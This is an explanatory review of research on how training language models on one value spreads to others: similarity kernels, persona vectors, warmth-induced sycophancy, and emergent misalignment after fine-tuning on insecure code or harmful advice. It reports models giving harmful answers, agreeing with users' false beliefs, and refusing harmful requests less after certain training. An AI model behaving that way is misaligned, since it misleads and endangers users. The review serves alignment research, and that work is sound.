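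The rats had probably learned that the lever predicted the taste of salt, while their bodies determined how good that taste was. Value still passed from the taste to the lever, but the taste had gone from bad to good. This fits Byrnes's account well, because the lever can activate the idea of salt whatever salt's current value. It doesn't contradict Millidge, who gives basic bodily rewards a separate role and says that learned concepts matter most when bodily needs are met. But it shows that knowing a cue's neighbours, and everything the animal has felt about it, isn't always enough to predict its value. It's unclear whether anything similar happens with abstract values such as fairness, since sodium appetite is innate.

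### Learners with human-like similarity judgements

If people generalise value through similarity, an AI system that judges similarity as they do might learn their values more easily. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) tested this idea in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*. They hoped that such a system would also learn more safely. For example, a robot scolded for stealing sweets should avoid other kinds of theft without having to try them.

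Their theory uses Gaussian process regression. A teacher and a student each have a kernel that gives the similarity of any two actions. The student hears the teacher's ratings of some actions and predicts the rest. In the simplest case, there are two rated actions with ratings y₀ and y₁, and one new action equally similar to both. The prediction is

c(y₀ + y₁) / (1 + b)

where c is the similarity between the new action and each rated one, b is the similarity between the two rated actions, and each action has a similarity of 1 to itself. Suppose the ratings are 2 and 1, and the teacher has c = 0.6 and b = 0.5.

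| Student's similarities | Prediction | Difference from the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the teacher's | 1.2 | 0 |
| c is 0.3 too low | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| b is 0.3 too low | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Both half the teacher's | 0.72 | 0.48 |

An error in the similarity between old and new actions does more harm here than an equal error in the similarity between the old actions. Wynn and colleagues reach the same conclusion for larger numbers of actions, under simplifying assumptions.

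The match between two sets of similarities is measured with a rank correlation, which compares only their order. In the last row of the table, the student's similarities are in the same order as the teacher's, so the correlation is perfect, yet the student's prediction is far off. The theory also compares the student's prediction with the teacher's, not with the teacher's actual opinion of the new action. If the teacher's own similarities are a poor guide to that opinion, matching them doesn't help.

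In the first set of simulations, a program repeatedly chose among actions with morality scores between −3 and 3. The researchers built the ideal kernel from those scores, then corrupted it by replacing some scores with random numbers. Across more than 2,300 runs, programs with less corrupted kernels earned more reward and chose fewer immoral actions. For kernel regression, the kernel's match with the ideal one correlated at 0.71 with average reward and −0.75 with the number of immoral actions. Programs whose kernels matched the ideal poorly enough did worse than one that used no similarities.

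These simulations can't show that human-like representations help, because the ideal kernel contained the answers. Corrupting it replaced right answers with wrong ones, so the drop in performance is unsurprising.

### Tests with human ratings

The main experiment used people's judgements of 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or stretching during a break from remote work. Two hundred people rated how similar pairs of actions were, from 0 to 100, with more than 20 ratings for each of the 1,225 pairs. Another 200 people rated the actions on ten qualities, including morality, honesty and difficulty, with 20 people for each quality.

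The learners took their similarities from 20 language models. For most of these, the researchers measured distances between the embeddings of the descriptions, but they asked four GPT models for similarity ratings directly. The match with human similarity ratings ranged from 0.06 to 0.40, so even the closest model matched them only moderately.

Each learner played a bandit task, a game of repeated choices with uncertain rewards. At each of 1,000 steps, it chose one of 10 actions drawn at random from a set of 25 and received that action's average human rating plus a little noise. It used Thompson sampling, which picks each action as often as it seems likely to be the best, so it tried uncertain actions as well as promising ones. Actions rated below 50 counted as bad. The learner then chose from the other 25 actions for another 1,000 steps, without learning any further.

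The table shows how the match with human similarity ratings correlated with each result. If human-like similarities help, the correlations should be positive for reward and negative for bad actions.

| Quality | Reward while learning | Bad actions while learning | Reward on new actions | Bad actions among new ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.63 | −0.69 |
| Integrity | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.61 | −0.51 |
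| Loyalty | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.60 | −0.56 |
| Social status | 0.13 | −0.19 | 0.55 | −0.66 |
| Compassion | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.53 | −0.56 |
| Popularity | 0.24 | −0.20 | 0.45 | −0.58 |
| Honesty | 0.08 | −0.12 | 0.41 | −0.29 |
| Fairness | 0.15 | −0.18 | 0.35 | −0.34 |
| Enjoyability | 0.31 | −0.15 | 0.23 | −0.22 |
| Difficulty | 0.13 | −0.17 | −0.24 | 0.22 |

More human-like learners did better on new actions for nine of the ten qualities. As the theory predicted, the similarities between old and new actions mattered most. For morality, the correlation between human-likeness and reward on new actions was 0.77 when the researchers measured human-likeness using only those similarities, and 0.50 when they used only similarities among the old actions.

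The evidence for safer learning is weaker. For morality, integrity, loyalty and compassion, the more human-like learners took more bad actions while learning. Wynn and colleagues explain that the extra bad actions had ratings just below 50, and that these learners took far fewer of the very bad ones. That would still count as safer, but the safety measure they chose doesn't support the claim on its own.

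The researchers report p-values below 0.0001 for nearly all these correlations, including correlations as small as 0.13. A correlation that small can have such a low p-value only if the researchers counted each of the 100 runs with each language model as a separate observation. The runs share 20 sets of similarities, so the smaller correlations are less certain than the p-values suggest.

Two further experiments tested whether the similarities themselves caused the difference. In one, the researchers gradually blended each language model's similarities with the human ones, and every model's results improved. In the other, nine chatbots played the game in text. Most averaged less than one immoral action per 1,000 steps, and the correlation between how human-like a chatbot's similarities were and how much reward it earned was only 0.1. Chatbots have already been trained extensively on what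 people approve of, so they had little left to learn from the game.

### Whether the similarities already contained the morals

People may have rated two actions as similar partly because both seemed wrong. Suppose a learner knows that stealing a quarter has a morality rating of 10 and paying for a cup of coffee has a rating of 80. It has to predict the rating for refusing to pay a taxi driver after a ride. If it averages the known ratings, weighted by similarity, the result depends on what "similar" means:

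| Basis of similarity | To stealing | To paying for coffee | Predicted rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the action is wrong | 0.6 | 0.2 | 27.5 |
| Whether it is about paying for a service | 0.2 | 0.6 | 62.5 |

The first learner would refuse to cheat the driver and the second might do it. If human similarity ratings are mostly of the first kind, the experiment shows that a learner does better when its similarities already encode moral opinions. That is less surprising than the claim that seeing the world as people do helps with learning their values.

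The design rules out the simplest version of this worry, because the question about similarity didn't mention morality and a different group rated the actions. But both groups were English-speaking internet users in the United States, so they probably shared many moral opinions.

A control experiment replaced the human similarities with ones based only on the length of each description, and also tested length as the reward. The table shows the average reward out of 100.

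| What earned reward | Human similarities: learning | Length similarities: learning | Human similarities: new actions | Length similarities: new actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 80.0 | 44.1 | 71.3 | 51.6 |
| Length | 70.2 | 80.4 | 48.3 | 44.3 |

Human similarities helped greatly when the reward was morality but did worse during learning when it was length, so they aren't better for every task. Length similarities did poorly on new actions even when length was the reward, which Wynn and colleagues attribute to a few unlucky splits of the actions. The length control can't separate moral similarity from general similarity of meaning, because the length of a description reflects neither.

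Of the ten qualities, human-like similarities helped most with morality and integrity, and least with enjoyability and difficulty, which have the least to do with right and wrong. We would expect this if the similarity ratings partly reflected moral judgments. But fairness doesn't fit the pattern, because its correlation was among the lowest. Wynn and colleagues suggest another explanation for difficulty, which is that people differ in ability and so don't rate it by a shared standard. The ten qualities also aren't independent tests, because people are likely to see an action they call immoral as dishonest and unkind too.

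A more direct test would measure how much the similarity of two actions depends on the gap between their moral ratings, remove that part, and see whether the rest still helps. Another test could ask people to judge similarity while ignoring whether the actions are right. If people's similarity judgments still helped, the case for human-like representations would be much stronger.

Even then, the learners wouldn't have come to human values by themselves, because people's ratings were the reward throughout. The learner with moral similarities would learn a reversed morality exactly as well. If we swap the two ratings in the example, so that stealing earns 90 and paying for coffee earns 20, it predicts 72.5 for cheating the driver.

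## Whether training one value into a language model moves the values near it

Training a language model to be honest may also make it kinder, blunter or more cautious. To predict these side effects, researchers represent each trained value as a vector. They then test whether training on one value also shifts a model's behaviour towards values whose vectors point in a similar direction.

### A vector for a value

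To make such a vector, researchers collect pairs of responses to the same prompts, one supporting the value and one opposing it. They record a language model's activations (its internal vectors) at one layer and average them over the words of each response. The vector for the value is the mean difference:

v = average of (h⁺ − h⁻)

where h⁺ and h⁻ are the averaged activations for the supporting and the opposing response. Lambert calls this a persona vector. Adding a multiple of it to the activations while the model writes strengthens the trait, and subtracting one weakens it.

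The table uses invented activations with two numbers each.

| Value | Average supporting response | Average opposing response | Persona vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | (4, 1) | (1, 2) | (3, −1) |
| Empathy | (2, 5) | (3, 1) | (−1, 4) |

The average honest response and the average empathetic response have a cosine similarity of 0.59, but the cosine similarity between the two persona vectors is −0.54. If similarity between persona vectors predicts side effects, training this model to be empathetic should make it less honest.

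The subtraction removes whatever the two responses have in common, such as subject and language, but not other differences that go along with the value. If the honest responses also tend to be longer, the honesty vector will partly track length. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, acknowledge this problem with the vectors they use.

### Training on one value at a time

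Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of the idea in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. They took 211 principles from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and reduced them to 66 values that a single response can support or violate. The values include giving honest feedback on creative work, avoiding a preachy tone and admitting uncertainty.

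The researchers trained each value separately into four base models, two from the Olmo family and two from the Qwen family, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They used both DPO and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example responses. For DPO, they were able to collect 4,000 existing preference pairs for each of 49 of the 66 values. For SFT, they generated 5,000 examples for each of the 66. Their comparisons use the 49 values trained with both methods.

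To measure the effects, they used 11,188 scenarios in which a model has to choose between two actions, each favoured by a different value. A judge model scored how well the response supported each value. Let a be the average score for some value before training and a′ the score afterwards, both between 0 and 1. The generalisation score G is

(a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the score rose or stayed the same

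(a′ − a) / a if it fell

Suppose a model scores 0.6 on avoiding a preachy tone. If training on honest feedback raises the score to 0.7, G is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, so training closed a quarter of the gap between 0.6 and 1. If training lowers the score to 0.45, G is −0.15/0.6 = −0.25.

Training one value had large side effects on the others. When the researchers trained the Qwen model with 8 billion parameters by DPO, G averaged 0.33 for the value they were training. For the other values, its average magnitude was 0.18, and the lowest score was −0.79. But every scenario forces a choice between two values, so a gain for one usually means a loss for another. G therefore measures changes in a model's priorities, not whether the model has become better or worse overall.

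### How well similarity predicts the side effects

Liu and colleagues compared five ways to represent a value before any training on it.

| Method | What represents the value |
|---|---|
| Description embedding | A sentence encoder's vector for the written definition |
| Behaviour embedding | The same encoder's mean difference between supporting and opposing responses |
| Weight difference | The difference in weights between a copy of the model trained on supporting responses and a copy trained on opposing ones |
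| Persona vector | The mean difference in the model's own activations |
| Gradient direction | The average direction in which DPO would push those activations |

Each method gives a cosine similarity for every pair of values, and these similarities were compared with G by rank correlation. The best methods, which use activations, reached a correlation of 0.45. Description embeddings reached only 0.05, and behaviour embeddings fell in between.

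Descriptions probably do badly because similar words can describe opposite behaviour. One value in the set is to ask necessary clarifying questions before starting a task, and another is to avoid asking unnecessary ones. Their definitions share many words, but training a model on the first could easily make it worse at the second. Sentence encoders have the same weakness with opposites in questionnaires about human values.

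A correlation of 0.45 accounts for about 20% of the variation in the ranks of G. If the data are roughly bell-shaped and we compare two pairs of values, the pair with the more similar vectors would have the larger G about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Part of the shortfall is unavoidable, because the cosine similarity between two values is the same in both directions, while training effects can run mainly one way. If training on honesty gave a G of 0.4 for admitting uncertainty, but training on admitting uncertainty gave a G of 0 for honesty, no symmetric measure could predict both scores. To see how much this matters, the researchers correlated each table of G scores with a version that averages the two directions. The correlation was 0.89, which they treat as a ceiling for any symmetric measure. One-way effects therefore explain only a small part of the gap between 0.45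 and a perfect correlation.

Random error in G doesn't explain much of the gap either, because the scores were very consistent across base models. The tables of G for any two base models correlated at 0.89 to 0.93 with DPO and at 0.87 to 0.94 with SFT. For predicting how training on a value will affect a new model, another model's results with the same training are therefore a much better guide than the similarity of the vectors.

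The correlation between a DPO table and an SFT table was only 0.58 to 0.69, even for the same base model. The side effects of training on a value therefore depended more on the training setup than on the base model. DPO and SFT also used different data, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the data.

### Why the correlation doesn't establish a cause

The side effects might come from correlations in the preference data rather than from similar vectors. Suppose people who write honestly also tend to write concisely. A language model trained on their text could then have similar vectors for honesty and concision, and in preference pairs collected for honesty, the preferred response would often be the more concise one. Training on those pairs would teach concision directly, even if the model represented the two values in unrelated directions.

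Overlap in the DPO data may explain some of the side effects, since a pair could be relevant to several values even though Liu and colleagues assigned it to only one. All four base models were also trained on the same pairs, which could explain why the side effects were so consistent. To check whether the training data held extra information, the researchers made new persona vectors from the training pairs. If overlap were the whole explanation, we might expect these vectors to predict G much better, but the improvement was small and not statistically significant. However, the researchers suggest that the training pairs contrast less sharply than responses written to support or oppose a value, which would make the new vectors less precise.

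### Similar maps of values in different models

The similarities between values were largely consistent across models. For each of the eight combinations of base model and training method, Liu and colleagues made a table of the persona-vector similarity between every two values. The average correlation between two tables was 0.84. They describe this as initial evidence for a value space that different models share. However, all the models came from two families, and language models generally learn from much the same public text.

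Models can represent the similarities between values in the same way without holding the same values. A persona vector gives the direction from responses that oppose a value to responses that support it, but not how often a model writes either kind. Two models could have identical persona vectors for honesty even if one usually tells the truth and the other usually lies.

The researchers also used persona vectors to sort 266 values from real conversations with Claude into four groups, which they call attunement, rigour, stewardship and integrity. These groups matched the measured side effects better than two earlier classifications did. But when the researchers repeated the sorting with another model, the two sets of groups were only moderately alike, with an agreement of 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The similarities among the 266 values correlated at 0.82 across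 the two models, so they seem more reliable than the groups based on them.

The researchers also tested whether similar values reinforce each other. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 64 sets of six values and measured each set's coherence, which is the average cosine similarity between its persona vectors. For example, if the three pairs in a set of three values had similarities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the set's coherence would be 0.3.

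They then tested how well each model kept to its values under pressure. They inserted a reply that violated one of the values into the conversation, as if the model had written it, and had the user ask for more. Models trained on more coherent sets more often returned to their trained values (rank correlation 0.43). Coherence calculated from written descriptions had a correlation of only 0.12, which could easily be due to chance.

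This could mean that similar values support each other, but the amount of training data could be a simpler explanation. Each value had 2,000 training pairs, so if six values are nearly the same, the model in effect gets 12,000 pairs for one value, which might make that value harder to dislodge. Coherent sets may also have contained more values that are easy to defend.

### Side effects of training in good traits

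In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) found that related values tend to appear together. They used DPO to train 15 values, one at a time, into eight versions of three language models, and had another model list the values expressed in each response. Models trained for creativity often expressed innovation, and those trained for justice often expressed fairness.

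These pairs are close to synonyms, so the judge may have given two names to the same quality. The researchers also combined training with an instruction to express the value, and in chat models the instruction had far more effect than the training. The table shows how often two versions of Mistral-Nemo expressed the intended value, averaged over the 15 values.

| Version | Neither | Instruction only | Training only | Both |
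|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.6% | 1.9% | 10.5% | 26.2% |
| Chat model | 2.8% | 42.9% | 4.5% | 48.8% |

The rise in related values in the chat models may therefore mostly reflect how they interpret an instruction. The base model is a better test, because the instruction had no effect on it until after training.

Other side effects were harder to predict from the values' names. Models trained for empathy, honesty or legality refused more harmful requests, while those trained for violence or deception refused fewer. Training for creativity lowered refusals even more than training for violence did. Training for any of the 15 values made the models more likely to validate the user's feelings.

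Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, studied one trait with better controls. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot responses in a warmer style without changing their content. They then fine-tuned five language models on the rewritten responses and tested them on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The table shows how much higher the warm models' error rates were than the original models'.

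| What the user's message contained | Increase in errors, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a false belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| The question, a false belief and an expression of emotion | 12.1 |

The increase with false beliefs is a sign of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong.

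To check whether any fine-tuning would have had this effect, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models gave shorter answers, but adjusting for length only reduced the average increase in errors from 7.4 points to 7.0. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before, and all but the smallest kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics.

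This is good evidence that training for warmth caused the errors, but it doesn't show how. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people often soften or hide the truth to be kind, so warmth and accuracy may conflict in the text that language models learn from. If so, their persona vectors might point in partly opposite directions, like those for honesty and empathy in the invented example. The researchers didn't measure the vectors for warmth and accuracy.

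Good behaviour can spread too. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) reports that rewarding a model for beneficial traits in several subject areas improved its behaviour across a suite of more than 50 tests unlike the training data. The trained model also resisted harmful prompts better than a comparable model. But because the training covered several areas, the result doesn't show one narrow value spreading to the rest.

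### Harmful behaviour that spreads from narrow training

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write computer code with security flaws. The models then gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. This is called emergent misalignment. According to *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), it occurred in about 20% of responses from GPT-4o and about 50% from the more recent GPT-4.1.

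A language model might represent both insecure code and bad medical advice as the work of someone careless or malicious, even though the subjects have little in common. Training on either could then move the model in the same direction. Similarly, a reward model that learns to prefer polite answers about tax may also prefer polite answers about gardening.

Several results fit this explanation. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which the effect appeared in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, and training a single rank-1 adapter was enough to cause it. Such an adapter can only add multiples of one fixed vector to the output of the layer it modifies. Haseeb and Tahir describe work by Soligo and colleagues, who found similar misalignment directions in models fine-tuned on different data and used a direction from one model to suppress misalignment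 in another.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared activations before and after narrow fine-tuning. The changes on training prompts overlapped moderately to strongly with the changes on unrelated test prompts. A model's activations on a test prompt before fine-tuning could also help predict how badly it would behave on that prompt afterwards.

Haseeb and Tahir looked for the parts of the network responsible. They fine-tuned three copies of a small Qwen model, one on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous advice about extreme sports. In each copy, they ranked 368 attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, by how far each head moved the activations towards that copy's misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies.

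Next, they replaced the output of each copy's top five heads with what the original model would have produced. As a control, they did the same with randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers | With top five heads replaced | With random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

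This shows that the selected heads contribute to the misalignment, since the random replacements had much less effect. It is weaker evidence that unrelated kinds of harmful training share a mechanism. The three copies came from the same model, and the researchers calculated all three directions from the same 50 pairs of responses, which would tend to make the directions alike. The table also covers only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each.

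*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives reasons for caution about the whole phenomenon. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost immediately, but most of that effect came from a difference in length between the good and bad examples. After the researchers removed this difference, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. The researchers also found only limited evidence of a stable internal sign of misalignment.

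### Changing the representation to test the cause

To find out whether movement along a direction causes the wider change in behaviour, researchers can interfere with that direction and keep the training data the same. One way is to remove the direction from every activation during training:

h − (h · v̂) v̂

where v̂ is the persona vector scaled to length 1. If h is (3, 4) and v̂ is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). The later layers then receive no information along v̂, so training gains nothing by changing the model in that direction.

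Another way is to add or subtract a fixed multiple of v̂ during training, which can have the opposite of the intended effect. Suppose the training data favour a value of 2 along the persona direction. If researchers subtract 3 from the activations in that direction, the model has to learn to add 5 to compensate, and it still adds 5 after the subtraction stops. If they add 2 instead, the model has nothing to learn in that direction.

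*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes experiments of both kinds by Drake and Eberstadt, who interfered with a persona direction linked to misalignment and used random directions as a control.

| Interference during training | Training method | Misaligned answers: none | Misaligned answers: persona direction | Misaligned answers: random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
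| Removing the direction | Low-rank | 4.75% | 1.6% | 4.4% |
| Removing the direction | Full | 21.4% | 9.8% | About the same as with none |
| Pushing away from the direction | Full | About 24% | About 51% | Lower than with none |

Low-rank training changes the weights only through small added matrices, while full training can change all of them. In the low-rank experiment, removing the direction reduced the spread, and the model still learned the narrow coding skill. The increase after pushing away from the direction may mean the model compensates, but it comes from a single experiment.

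Earlier work found similar results. According to *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Casademunt and colleagues removed selected directions while fine-tuning models on insecure code, then tested the models with those directions left in. Misalignment fell about tenfold in one model and about sixfold in another. Chen and colleagues prevented models from acquiring unwanted traits by adding the persona vector during training.

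These are the best tests of cause, and they show that movement along particular directions accounts for much of the spread. It doesn't account for all of it, since 9.8% of answers remained misaligned in the second experiment. The direction alone also doesn't determine what training will do. When Drake and Eberstadt trained a 32-billion-parameter model on insecure code, low-rank training moved its activations towards the persona, but full training on the same data did not.

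*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on a test of honesty from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering the fine-tuned model with an honesty vector taken from the original version raised honesty to 79.4% or 74.6%, depending on the method, and reduced misaligned answers to 24.2% or 20.8%. So moving the model towards honesty also improved its other behaviour. But many answers stayed misaligned even with honesty well above its original level, so a loss of honesty doesn't explain all of the misalignment.

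None of these experiments tests whether the similarity of two values' vectors determines how much training on one value affects the other. To test that, researchers could train a model on one value while removing the vector of another, and repeat this for many pairs of values. If Liu and colleagues' correlation is causal, removing the second vector should reduce the side effects most when the two vectors are very similar.

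### From behaviour to reward scores

All of these experiments measure how language models behave after training, and none reports the scores of a separate reward model. What we can infer about scores depends on the kind of reward model.

A language model trained with DPO is also an implicit reward model. Its score for a response is β times the logarithm of the response's probability after training divided by its probability under the reference model. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, one honest and one dishonest, and training on another value raises the honest one's probability from 50% to 60%. With β at 0.1, as in Liu and colleagues' experiments, the honest response's score rises from 0 to 0.018 and the dishonest one's falls to −0.022. So if a DPO-trained model behaves more honestly than its reference model, the implicit scores of at least some honest responses must have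 risen. When there are many possible responses, we can't tell which scores rose, or whether the model would rank a given pair correctly.

A model can assign slightly higher probability to aligned responses than to misaligned ones in fixed pairs, and still often write misaligned ones. Haseeb and Tahir's medical model gave the aligned responses a slightly higher log-probability per token, averaged over the pairs for the nine test prompts, but 38.9% of the new answers it wrote to the same prompts were misaligned. A test that only compares fixed responses would have missed most of the misalignment.

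A reward model with a separate head has its own weights, so a language model's behaviour is no direct evidence about its scores. But persona vectors have an exact role in the simplest case. For a linear head on a fixed encoder, each rating changes the score gap between two other responses in proportion to the dot product of the two displacements. A persona vector is an average of such displacements. If the head's weights start at zero, one step of size η on all the preference pairs for value 1 therefore changes the average score gap for value 2 by

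½ η v₁ · v₂

The dot product of the invented honesty and empathy vectors is −7. A step of size 0.1 on the honesty pairs raises the average gap between honest and dishonest responses by 0.5 and lowers the gap between empathetic and unempathetic ones by 0.35. The same step on the empathy pairs raises the empathy gap by 0.85 and lowers the honesty gap by 0.35. The side effect is 70% as large as the intended effect when training on honesty but only 41% when training on empathy, because the empathy vector is longer. Cosine similarity doesn't reflect this difference because it ignores length.

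The formula requires vectors made from the representations that the reward head takes as input, usually those at the last token. Liu and colleagues averaged representations over whole responses in language models, so we can't infer from their correlation of 0.45 how well persona vectors would predict side effects in a reward model. Researchers could test this by training a reward model on the preference pairs for one value and measuring its accuracy on the pairs for the others.
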